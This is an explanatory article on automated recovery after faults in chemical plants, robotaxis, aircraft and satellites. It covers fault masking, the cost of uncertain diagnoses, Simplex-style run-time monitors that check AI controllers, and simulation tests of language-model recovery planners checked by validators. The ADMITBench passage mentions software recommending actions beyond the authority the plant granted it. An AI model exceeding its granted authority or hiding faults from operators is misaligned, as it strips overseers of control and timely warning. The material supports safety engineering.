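# Automated recovery after failure in AI-controlled plants and vehicles: when it helps and when it causes harm

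## What automated recovery is and where AI enters it

In automated recovery, software acts after a fault to restore a function or reach a safe state, without a prior human command. For example, a satellite's computer switches off a malfunctioning control unit and starts the spare, or a driverless car loses its main power supply and pulls over on the backup. Engineers have built such mechanisms for more than half a century, mostly from rules and mathematical models fixed in advance. AI is a more recent addition, and now appears in software that recognises faults, controllers that learn by trial and error, language models that propose how to recover from a plant fault, and the driving software of robotaxis.

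Engineers define the basic terms slightly differently. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), uses "failure" only for a permanent loss of a required function and "malfunction" for an intermittent one. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, counts any departure from correct service as a failure, however brief. Simpler definitions are enough to follow an accident. A fault is a defect in a program or in a component such as a sensor or actuator (a part that moves something, like a valve motor), and it may have no visible effect yet. A failure is the loss of a function the system is supposed to perform. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to injury or damage under unfavourable conditions. For example, debris in a coolant valve is a fault. If it lets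 too little coolant through, cooling has failed, and the reactor's overheating is a hazard. A safe state is one the system can remain in without unacceptable risk, such as a reactor being shut down and cool.

### One blocked valve, step by step

A stirred-tank reactor is a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat while coolant carries it away. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) provides a simulated reactor on which researchers can test recovery methods. Ordinary feedback controllers hold its temperature, liquid level and inlet flow steady. If debris lodges in the coolant valve, less coolant passes at any given opening.

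The software detects a fault by comparing the measured coolant flow with the flow its model predicts for the current valve opening. Control engineers call the difference a residual, and the software reports a fault when the residual stays large for long enough. How long to wait is a matter of judgement, because a longer wait reduces false alarms but lets more heat build up.

The software must then locate the fault, which is difficult because different faults can make a reactor overheat. In the simulated reactor, a cooling valve that cannot open far limits cooling in the same way as fouling, a layer of deposit on the heat-exchange surface. Coolant flow can distinguish the two, because it is low when the valve is blocked and high when a working valve has opened wide to compensate for fouling. A temperature sensor that reads too high can also trigger an alarm when the cooling is working normally.

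Next the software chooses a response, such as reducing the flow of reactants so the reaction gives off less heat, and sends the command. It still has to check the result, because a valve may not move when commanded. For slow actions, Vyas and colleagues add continuous monitoring that compares the plant's actual course with the predicted one.

Finally, the system must tell the people in charge that a fault has occurred. NASA's software handbook treats announcing a fault as a task alongside detecting it. One example it gives is abnormal heat during re-entry, which, if announced, could have led a crew or ground team to inspect the craft or change the mission. This step is easy to neglect because the equipment may run just as well without it.

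Haste and Moore, in a paper on measuring how well fault management works, describe the whole sequence as a control loop above the ordinary ones. They sort its measures into two classes, estimating the system's state and controlling that state. Recovery can go wrong in estimation, if the diagnosis is false, or in control, if the response to a correct diagnosis is too weak or too late. *CPS Engineering* (2021), a review of engineering methods for computer-controlled physical systems, warns that slow detection and reconfiguration let an error spread. It lists as an open question how to prove that recovery always begins while enough control remains.

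### Four ways to respond

The mildest response is to compensate within the same controller. As debris builds up, the temperature controller opens the coolant valve further and the temperature stays where it was. Ordinary feedback does this, so nobody has to design it as recovery. However, compensating uses up margin (unused control capacity), and none is left once the valve is fully open.

Switching to a backup preserves the full function. If a coolant valve fails, the plant sends coolant through a parallel line, but it may have no other backup until someone repairs the valve. Engineers call this reconfiguration, their term for any recovery that changes which components, controllers or settings are in use.

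The plant can also continue with reduced function, with less reactant flowing into the reactor, less heat coming out and less product made. The equivalent in cars is "limp-home mode". SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary of automated driving, uses the phrase for a vehicle with restricted speed, steering or braking on its way to a stop. The remaining response is to stop, which gives up the function entirely to reach a safe state.

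Many systems work through several of these in order. On the satellite Eu:CROPIS, which *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) uses as a case study, two interchangeable units control the magnetic coils that turn the satellite. After a minor error, the recovery software may restart the unit or switch to the other one. After a severe error it must switch, and if errors recur on the second unit, it puts the satellite into safe mode. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes a similar series of levels for satellites in general, from faults that a device repairs itself to faults in the onboard software that trigger a watchdog alarm. Engineers call the outcome "fail-operational" if the satellite returns to its previous mode and "fail-safe" if it ends in a safe mode.

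### When stopping is safe

Operators can often shut down a chemical plant by stopping the feed, keeping the coolant flowing and waiting. But material already in the vessel may go on reacting, and a shutdown stops production, so operators first look for a safe way to keep the plant running.

An aircraft in flight has no such option. It must stay controllable until it lands, so recovery means finding another way to control it. *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* (2021) simulates this with conventional control rather than AI. The vertical stabiliser, the fin that keeps the nose pointing forward, fails in each of 100 runs. The software detects the loss and uses differential thrust, more power on one side than on the other, to bring the aircraft back on course and within its limits. This simulation of one known fault shows that such a recovery is possible, but not how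 often it would work in service.

A car lies in between, because it can nearly always stop, though not safely everywhere. The stopped state that an automated vehicle tries to reach is called the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that a person or the driving system may bring about to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

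That definition requires only a reduction in risk. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be "minimal" in any objective sense. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, read the term more generously, as the least risky state for the current situation, but they too say that this state is not necessarily safe. The definition sets no threshold for acceptable risk. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), following earlier work by Stolte and colleagues, applies such a threshold and does not count a minimal risk condition as a safe state if its risk is above the accepted level.

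The safety of an automatic stop depends largely on where the car stops. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) treats stopping on a wide shoulder with emergency flashers on as the easy case, and asks whether a stop in an active traffic lane can count as a minimal risk condition at all. SAE's text allows both a stop in the vehicle's current path and a longer manoeuvre out of traffic. The location matters little in a car park. The EU's rules for automated valet parking, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), cap the speed at 30 km/h and require the car to go directly to a minimal risk condition when it sustains recognised damage. The same response on a city street can endanger other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases, including a driverless car in Austin that reportedly blocked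 an ambulance heading to a fatal shooting.

Regulators have not settled the matter. A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN drafting papers speak of a "mitigated risk condition", a more modest name. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed UN guidance on automated driving systems, leaves the end state open: stopping in lane, on the shoulder, beyond a highway exit or in the nearest parking spot are all possible examples. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a comment that SAE made in April 2026 on the reporting rules. By SAE's reading, the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place. If manufacturers report on that basis, their figures for failed fallbacks will leave out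 some of the stops that matter most to other road users. (A fallback is the prearranged action or controller that takes over when the normal one is no longer reliable.)

### Where AI enters, and where fixed logic still decides

AI can enter automated recovery at detection and diagnosis. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a survey, describes FaultNet, a neural network that estimates how much effectiveness a spacecraft's actuator has lost and any bias in its output. The estimates go to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Other designs combine learned and conventional parts. In one by Jin and Yang, the learned part corrects for uncertainty about how the craft's mass is distributed, while a conventional adaptive rule compensates for actuator faults. Their evidence of stable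 control comes from simulation.

Learned control is harder to apply in chemical plants. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that a plant must never violate certain safety and quality limits and cannot supply the large amounts of data that training needs. Many processes therefore still run on simple controllers and recipes that engineers wrote by hand. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning only to tune the numbers in such a recipe.

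Language models enter at the choice of response. In the design of Vyas and colleagues, software gives the model a description of the fault and the relevant plant documents, and the model proposes an action. A validator, a separate program that checks a proposed recovery action before it reaches the equipment, then computes a verdict,

z = V(x, â, K, M),

from the state of the plant x, the proposed action â, a structured store of plant knowledge K and a model of the plant's behaviour M. The action goes ahead only if the verdict is "accept". Otherwise the model receives the reason for the rejection and tries again, up to a fixed limit, after which control passes to a fallback that engineers built in advance.

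The validator can be symbolic or simulation-based. A symbolic validator checks whether the named valves and pumps exist and whether the plant can move to the proposed operating mode. It is fast and takes little computation, but it would accept a target temperature that the reactor cannot reach because its coolant valve is already fully open. A simulation-based validator can catch that error by simulating the action on a digital copy of the plant, but it takes longer.

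In this design, conventional controllers still run the temperature loop, the interlocks (fixed rules that block dangerous combinations of settings) stay in place, and the language model never operates a valve. Vyas and colleagues advise leaving the language model out where a rule base already covers the problem, where the plant needs a reaction within milliseconds, or where the possible faults are few enough for fixed logic. Their tutorial supports the reasoning behind the design, but it gives no performance figures, so it cannot show how often the recovery succeeds.

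In driverless cars, AI is involved in more of the recovery process. Tandon and colleagues describe the usual layers of driving software: perception recognises objects, prediction estimates where they will go, planning computes a path, and control turns it into steering and braking. Machine learning has driven much of the recent progress in these layers. A car that has to pull over uses the same layers to find a gap and a place to stop, so a perception error can both cause the emergency and disrupt the response. A simpler backup is what SAE International calls a "failure mitigation strategy", a vehicle function separate from the driving system that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path if the driving system is wholly disabled. Staff can also provide remote assistance, advising the vehicle without continuously driving it.

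### What evidence from conventional automation can tell us about AI

Much of the evidence on automated recovery comes from aircraft, power grids and ships whose automation contained no AI. The findings that apply best to AI systems are those about the people in charge. Kröger and Brettin describe the remote operator of a stranded car as someone who has had little to do, may have several vehicles to watch, and must suddenly understand a complicated scene from incomplete data. They expect more errors as a result, though they base this more on argument and earlier literature than on their own measurements. A pilot or control-room operator is in much the same position when automation hands back a problem, whether or not that automation uses AI.

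According to Avižienis and colleagues, conventional recovery fails when the recovery mechanism itself contains a mistake or when faults differ from those its designers assumed. Learned systems share both weaknesses and add others. A language model may name a component that does not exist, propose an action beyond an actuator's limits, or give different answers to the same question. A supplier may also change a cloud-hosted model without notice, which makes earlier tests a weaker guide to its current behaviour.

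AI can also make mistakes when nothing is broken. Koopman reports that the technical investigation of the 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian identified no hardware or software failure; the system could not interpret what had happened. Fixed-rule automation can also meet situations its designers never considered, so the difference is one of degree. But engineers can read a fixed rule and list the conditions that trigger it, which they cannot do in the same way for a trained network. Error rates from conventional equipment are therefore poor estimates for a learned system, while findings about tired, idle or badly informed operators are a reasonable starting point.

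### Three outcomes

Sometimes recovery works. The software identifies the blocked valve, reduces the flow of reactants while there is still spare cooling capacity, confirms that the temperature has settled and alerts the operator, who arranges a repair.

In other cases, the recovery software correctly carries out a response meant for a situation that does not exist. The consequences range from waste to injury. Vyas and colleagues include a mild case in a simulated mixing plant, where a faulty sensor can cause a needless switch from a working main pump to the bypass. The Cruise robotaxi wrongly registered a side impact when a person was under its wheels, and it pulled over.

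Recovery can also mask a hazard by compensating for a fault so that the monitored quantities stay normal while the fault persists or grows. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can "conceal a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy", so practical designs generally combine it with error detection. Some control methods hide faults on purpose. *A Data-driven Adaptive Controller Reconfiguration for Fault Mitigation* (Zakeri, 2019) describes "fault hiding", which places software between the controller and the damaged equipment so that the controller receives signals as if nothing were wrong. This is harmless if the same software raises an alarm. Without an alarm, operators who watch only the reactor's temperature may not learn of the debris in the valve until the valve can open no further.

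## Theory: why recovery can prevent harm, cause it or hide it

A hypothetical tank shows how long masking can delay the discovery of a fault. The tank supplies a process with 60 litres of liquid a minute, and an inlet valve refills it at up to 100 litres a minute. A seam then begins to leak, at a rate that starts at zero and grows by 1 litre a minute every minute. After t minutes, the leak runs at t litres a minute and t²/2 litres have escaped. An alarm sounds when the tank is 200 litres short.

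If the inflow stays at 60 litres a minute, every litre that leaks lowers the level, and the level alarm sounds after 20 minutes, when 200 litres have leaked. With a perfect level controller, the inlet valve opens by exactly as much as the leak grows. The level stays constant for 40 minutes, until the valve is fully open and 800 litres have leaked. It then takes another 20 minutes to fall far enough to trigger the alarm, which sounds after 60 minutes, when 1,800 litres have leaked. Because the controller raises the inflow from the start, an alarm set to sound when the inflow reaches 70 litres a minute would go off after 10 minutes, when 50 litres have leaked.

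| Arrangement | Alarm sounds after | Leaked by then | Inlet capacity still unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inflow, alarm on level | 20 min | 200 L | 40 L/min |
| Level control, alarm on level | 60 min | 1,800 L | none |
| Level control, alarm on inflow | 10 min | 50 L | 30 L/min |

The valve's unused capacity matters as much as the lost liquid. When the level alarm sounds in either case, the tank is losing a net 20 litres a minute. With fixed inflow, operators can still open the valve further and hold the level for another 20 minutes while they look for the leak, whereas with level control the valve is already fully open. If the leak had stopped growing at 30 litres a minute, the level alarm would never have sounded under level control, and the tank would have kept leaking 1,800 litres an hour.

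Compensation keeps the level normal for 40 minutes, which may be long enough to repair the seam or shut down in an orderly way, but only if someone knows about the leak. An alarm on inflow would never detect a steady leak of 5 litres a minute, and an ordinary rise in demand could trigger it when there is no leak. A second flow meter at the outlet would help, because the leak equals inflow minus outflow while the level is steady.

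The level controller in this example uses ordinary feedback and no AI. A learned controller that held the level equally well would hide the leak for just as long.

### Why people miss a fault that automation is correcting

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how automatic control in process plants can "camouflage" a failure, so that trends "do not become apparent until they are beyond control". Engineers of the time listed gradual loss of performance under stress as an advantage of people over machines. Bainbridge advised against copying it, because gradual decline in a machine is much harder to notice than a sudden breakdown, and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Bainbridge also recommended that the automation monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement.

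Even an attentive operator may not notice the inlet valve creeping open. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happened. The level display in the tank example is flat for 40 minutes.

An operator who does respond to the alarm then has to catch up. In plants run by hand, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm has no such time and must act on very little information. Bainbridge bases this argument on earlier studies and knowledge of industry, not on a new experiment. The plants had no AI, but the same limits of attention and memory should apply to people who supervise AI-controlled systems.

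In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Norman (1989) agreed about the symptoms but blamed a lack of feedback rather than automation itself. In Norman's thought experiment, a captain hands control to the autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. On both flights, something slowly pulls the aircraft to one side. The first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and wonder why. The autopilot would make the same corrections silently, and the crew would notice only by chance.

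Norman supports this with aviation cases, including a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine until it could compensate no further. In another case, which a captain reported to NASA in 1987, fuel was leaking from one wing. The autopilot kept the aircraft level by turning the control wheel, but none of the three crew members remarked on it, though the wheel was in full view. They investigated only because the second officer saw the level falling in a tank that was not supposed to be in use. Norman later took part in an informal replay in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also missed the wheel's position despite having read the report of the original incident. Displaying the controller's effort in the cockpit is therefore not enough to ensure that the crew notices it.

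A third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no reply, but this captain rarely replied. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned similarly subtle incapacitation, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. Norman takes this as evidence that the real problem is lack of communication, whether by a person or a machine. It also weakens the thought experiment, which relies on a talkative first officer. Three selected cases cannot show how often human crews would do better than an autopilot, but they do show that a failure can go unnoticed even when the relevant information is visible.

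Norman explains that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it, so their task seems complete once the device performs its function. Norman considers adding alarms a poor remedy because a separate threshold on every instrument produces many unreliable warnings that confuse or irritate people. It would be easy to write a program that watches for one known pattern, such as steadily increasing rudder, but the technology of 1989 could not recognise an unanticipated anomaly and mention it as naturally as a colleague would. The plant knowledge stored in Vyas and colleagues' design supplies some of what Norman found missing, but the software would still have to present its findings in a way that operators notice.

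Resilience engineering, a field that David Woods and Erik Hollnagel helped to found, studies how systems cope when events exceed what their designers planned for. Researchers in the field call the pattern in the tank decompensation. Automatic control first offsets a growing disturbance, then runs out of capacity, and the system suddenly deteriorates. In the tank, the first phase lasts 40 minutes. A manager who looked only at the level records from that phase would see perfect performance and could not tell whether the valve was a quarter open or almost fully open.

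Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, lists decompensation as one of three ways systems break down, and argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise. This is partly because staff also compensate. They anticipate bottlenecks and fill gaps, so others in the organisation do not see why the spare capacity is there and may cut it. A long record of smooth operation is therefore weak evidence that much margin remains.

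These arguments apply to disturbances that persist or grow. An autopilot corrects for gusts all the time, and a crew alerted to each one would soon ignore the alerts. Telling a passing disturbance from the start of a fault is difficult and requires a diagnosis.

### When an uncertain diagnosis justifies recovery

Software can rarely be certain of its diagnosis, so it risks applying the right remedy to the wrong problem. Whether to take that risk depends on how good the diagnosis is and on what the alternatives would cost. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right. Recovery then leads to a loss R if the diagnosis is right and a larger loss W if it is wrong. Stopping leads to a loss S, which lies between the two. Averaged over many such cases, the loss from attempting recovery is

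pR + (1 − p)W.

Recovery is the better choice when this is smaller than S, which rearranges to

p > (W − S)/(W − R).

Suppose that R is 1 and W is 100, in any unit of harm. In a plant where stopping does little harm, with S at 5, recovery is worthwhile only if the diagnosis has a probability of at least about 0.96 of being right. If stopping is itself dangerous, with S at 40, a probability of about 0.61 is enough. Software that is right 90% of the time should stop in the first case and attempt recovery in the second. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such losses on a common scale for a reactor and an aircraft.

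Equivalently, the highest acceptable chance of a wrong diagnosis is (S − R)/(W − R), the extra loss from stopping divided by the extra loss from being wrong. It is about 4% in the first case and 39% in the second. Designers can therefore make recovery worthwhile by limiting the damage from a mistake as well as by improving the diagnosis. If the software chooses a milder, reversible action that cuts W from 100 to 20, the required probability of a correct diagnosis in the first case drops from 0.96 to 0.79.

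In practice p is hard to know. Suppose a neural network reports 97% confidence in diagnoses that are right only 90% of the time. With S at 5, the software would attempt recovery every time, with an average loss of 10.9, more than twice the loss from stopping. A network that must choose from a fixed list of faults may also give a high score to the closest match when the real fault is not on the list.

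Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose rules for how learned components should pass on such judgements in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They focus on vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models. A component that recognises a pedestrian should also pass on its evidence, an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which its output is reliable. If those conditions do not hold, it should report "unknown". Recovery software could then stop or investigate instead of acting on a guess. The paper is a research agenda that gives reasons for this design but does not measure how well it works.

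The harm done by stopping is also uncertain, partly because needless stops change how people behave. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a lift with a fighter aircraft. A lift door should almost never fail to detect a person in its way, and a false alarm does little harm because passengers can take the stairs. In the aircraft, one pilot warned that a single needless intervention by the ground-collision system would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The harm from that false alarm would then include the loss of the system's protection on later flights.

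### Waiting for more information

Software can also wait, or run a test such as moving a valve slightly to see whether the flow changes. Suppose that a test reveals for certain whether the diagnosis is right, and that the fault does additional damage C while the test runs. The software then attempts recovery if the diagnosis was right and stops if it was wrong. The average loss is

C + pR + (1 − p)S.

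With p at 0.9 and the earlier values of 1 for R, 5 for S and 100 for W, this comes to C + 1.4, compared with 5 for stopping at once and 10.9 for immediate recovery. The test is therefore worthwhile if C is below 3.6. Real tests are less reliable, so they are worth less.

The damage from waiting often grows as the fault develops. The tank with level control loses 150 litres during a ten-minute wait that starts at minute 10, and 550 litres during one that starts at minute 50. Masking makes the damage harder to judge, because waiting seems harmless while the level stays normal. Waiting also uses up the margin that any later recovery depends on.

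Bainbridge's advice depends largely on how fast the process changes. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the automation should do it. Otherwise, a person or an automatic system has to stabilise the process. People can do this if the process can safely be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if no such response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Between these extremes, operators may be able to "buy time" with manual responses that they have practised until they are second nature.

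Bainbridge was writing about people, but software can gain time in the same way. A simple controller could reduce the flow of reactants at once while an operator or a slower language model diagnoses the fault. This suits cases in which the first action causes little loss and is easy to undo.

Human supervisors face the same choice about timing. Dekker and Woods studied it with controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, using a proposed system in which pilots would choose more of their own flight paths and the air traffic controller would handle only exceptions. A controller who waits for more evidence that something is wrong has less time left to act. To choose well, the person or program in charge needs to know the last moment at which intervention can still succeed.

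### How a backup can guarantee safety

For some systems, engineers can calculate that moment. This approach is called run-time assurance because a program checks safety while the system is running, not only in tests beforehand. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that does the normal work without any guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller on standby, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used the design to test and update new controllers on safety-critical equipment. It now attracts interest because the high-performance controller can be a neural network that nobody knows how to verify.

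If the monitor waits until a safety limit is broken, it may be too late to recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is still within its safety limits because it hasn't hit anything, but no controller can save it. They therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the safety limits now from the smaller set of recoverable states, from which the system can keep satisfying them. The backup has to take over while the car is still in a recoverable state.

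For a car heading straight at a wall, this set has a simple formula. At speed v, with brakes that can slow the car at a rate a, the car needs a distance of

d = v²/(2a)

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. The main controller may do as it likes until its next command would leave the car with less than its stopping distance, at which point the monitor switches to full braking.

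The car starts in a recoverable state. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the state it would put the car in, and lets the command through only if the backup could still stop the car from there. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately, and it can succeed because the previous check established that it could stop the car from its current state. This guarantees that the car never leaves the set of recoverable states, however badly the main controller behaves. Engineers can therefore replace or retrain that controller without repeating the proof.

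This set may have no simple formula for a complex machine. The monitor can then simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that the machine stays within its limits and ends in a known safe state. That state may be a standstill for a ground vehicle, a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft, or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors, so it helps if the machine can reach a safe state quickly.

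Even the backup can be an unverified program. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks at run time can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally issue unsafe commands. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the backup only proposes escape routes and the monitor checks each one, so if a new proposal fails, the aircraft can still follow the last route that passed. This is the best theoretical case for letting AI plan a recovery, since a bad plan does no harm as long as the check is sound and an older plan still works.

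The guarantee covers only the limits that designers have written down. A car that stops safely short of a wall may still block an ambulance if designers wrote no rule about ambulances. Two limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If each danger has its own recovery function, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary as a result. A combined design could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

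Handing control back is another weak point. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), the backup in the traditional design keeps control permanently once it takes over, and researchers have done little work on how to hand control back. If the monitor does so as soon as the danger has passed, the faulty controller may cause the same danger again, and rapid switching between the two can wear out equipment. Hobbs and colleagues describe alternatives such as holding the backup manoeuvre for a fixed time or waiting until a person has assessed the problem. Keeping the backup in charge prevents the faulty controller from causing the danger again, but the system may then be unable to do its job.

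Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts can also fail or be attacked.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies to a real car only if its mathematical model of the car is accurate. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. A monitor set for dry-road braking will switch to the backup only 25 metres from the wall, and the car will hit the wall at about 14 metres per second (roughly 50 km/h), even though both the monitor and the backup worked as designed.

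The same problem is more serious when equipment is faulty, because a fault changes what the machine can do. Worn brakes shrink the set of recoverable states, and a sudden brake failure can put the car outside that set without any bad command from the main controller. A guarantee derived for fault-free equipment may therefore fail just when recovery is needed. Designers can assume the weakest braking they consider plausible, but a car that always allows for a wet road will brake needlessly on a dry one.

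Recovery depends just as much on accurate sensors. If the distance sensor reads 10 metres too high, the monitor will switch to the backup when the wall is only 15 metres away, and even on a dry road the car will hit it at about 13 metres per second. Some designs therefore include a further monitor that looks for missing, outdated or implausible readings and keeps the backup from acting on them. As Hobbs and colleagues note, a failed navigation unit must not cause an aircraft to roll upside down and pull towards the ground. But blocking the backup also removes its protection for as long as the readings are bad.

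This problem is harder in driverless vehicles, because learned software estimates where the obstacles are. Zheng and colleagues include a Simplex layer in their design, but they warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions inevitably affect the system's description of its surroundings. If the perception software does not detect a wall, the monitor will not brake for it.

### Why shared causes defeat redundancy

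The remaining condition is that the main controller and its backup do not fail together. Suppose each of two computers fails on 1 trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 trip in a million. Now suppose 5% of each computer's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a shared power supply or the same programming error. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and they raise the rate at which both computers fail to about 51 trips in a million. A third identical computer would barely help, because the shared cause would still disable all three on 50 trips in a million.

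*Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) describes how prepared procedures no longer applied during the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. An earthquake and tsunami cut off both AC and DC power across several reactor units, and operators could no longer monitor or control key cooling functions. They improvised, using car batteries to power sensors to find out what state the plant was in.

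Feary and Roth object more generally that many risk calculations start from the frequency of rare, independent events, while accidents often combine several circumstances. They cite Boeing figures showing that most of 75 fatal commercial jet accidents between 2003 and 2012 involved no major component failure. Multiplying the failure rates of individual parts therefore leaves out much of the risk. However, these aircraft had conventional automation, and the figures do not show what share of the accidents had a common cause.

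A spare is also useless if nothing switches to it. Feary and Roth describe a Boeing 737 that crashed on approach to Amsterdam in 2009 after the radar altimeter on the captain's side had failed. The first officer's side had a second altimeter, but the automatic throttle used data from the failed one and reduced thrust, and the aircraft stalled. The crew knew the altimeter had failed but did not realise how this would affect the throttle.

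Learned software makes independence harder to achieve. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that duplicate computers remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design errors, which are both common in learned components. Two copies of the same network will make the same mistake on the same image. The paper proposes using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which share fewer weaknesses. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a camera and a laser scanner usually fail in different circumstances but dense fog can impair both.

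In Vyas and colleagues' design, the language model and the validator work quite differently, but they can also share a source of error. If both rely on plant records that wrongly list a stuck bypass valve as working, the language model may propose using the valve and the validator may approve the proposal.

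## Simulation tests of AI systems that plan and carry out recovery

Researchers have tested AI recovery planners almost entirely on simulated plants. In the tests published in 2025 and 2026, a language model does part of the control-room operator's job. When something fails, it chooses an action that should keep the plant running within its limits. The models often kept a plant running that would have shut down under basic control. But in one study that compared them with full conventional control, they prevented no more shutdowns than it did, and they frequently intervened when the plant would have settled by itself.

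### How a language-model planner works

*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) divides the operator's job among several programs, only two of which normally use a language model. Suppose deposits build up on the heat-exchange surface of the stirred-tank reactor described earlier. A monitoring program compares the sensor readings with their usual ranges in fault-free operation. It detects that the cooling valve is almost fully open and the temperature is still rising, then reports this symptom and the likely fault, fouling.

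The software then looks up the relevant facts about the plant in a graph database, where engineers have linked each pump and valve to its functions, the operating states that use it and the limits it must stay within. A query starting from the fault collects the connected entries and adds them to the prompt, so the language model receives a short extract instead of the full manuals and piping diagrams.

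In the first call, the model chooses a target operating state. In the second, it turns that choice into commands. For the reactor, these are new setpoints (target values) for temperature, level and inlet flow, and ordinary controllers then move the valves. When a surface is fouled, lowering the inlet flow is the useful change.

The validator then tries the commands on a simulated copy of the plant with the same fault, and rejects them if the copy breaks a limit or recovers too slowly. After a rejection, the model tries again. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues recommends telling the model which limit its proposal broke, by how much and on which actuator, because models correct themselves much faster with these details than after a rejection alone. The reactor tests allowed five retries before an engineered fallback took over.

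### What the checks catch and miss

The tutorial recommends symbolic checks for choosing a route through the plant. These take so little computation that the model can make many attempts, but they do not calculate temperatures or flows. The tutorial recommends simulated checks for changing setpoints. These calculate temperatures and flows but take more computation, so the model gets fewer attempts. Many recoveries need both checks in turn, and the software must then track which stage failed, or it may send the model back to redo a good decision.

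Simulation can test an action only against faults that engineers have modelled, and only as far ahead as the simulation runs. It also cannot establish whether the action follows plant procedure. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes software that correctly diagnoses a loss of cooling but then recommends an action that is unacceptable because it relies on a suspect flow reading or exceeds the authority the plant has given the software. The framework therefore checks the evidence and authority behind each proposal as well as its predicted effect, and a good result on one check cannot make up for failing another. Because "hold", "verify" and "escalate" count as valid answers, software with an incomplete diagnosis can still pass by asking for help, which limits the harm if its diagnosis is wrong.

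### Results on a mixing plant and a reactor

Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested their planner on two simulated plants, using two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. In one of them, a mixing plant, three tanks empty into a fourth through either a main pump or a bypass. Four of the five faults make the main pump route unusable, but the fifth, a faulty sensor, does not, so switching to the bypass in that case is an overreaction. They ran each model ten times per fault.

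| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: pump failure | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10/10 | 5/10 |
| Mixing: clogged line | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Mixing: leak | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor: fouling | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10/10 | 4/10 |

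For the mixing plant, the paper reports 60 successes in 60 runs for GPT-4.1-mini and 51 in 60 for GPT-4o-mini. These totals probably include the ten fault-free trials that each model completed, because five faults with ten runs each make only 50. On the faults alone, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. Runs took an average of 32.7 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini and 40.7 seconds with GPT-4o-mini.

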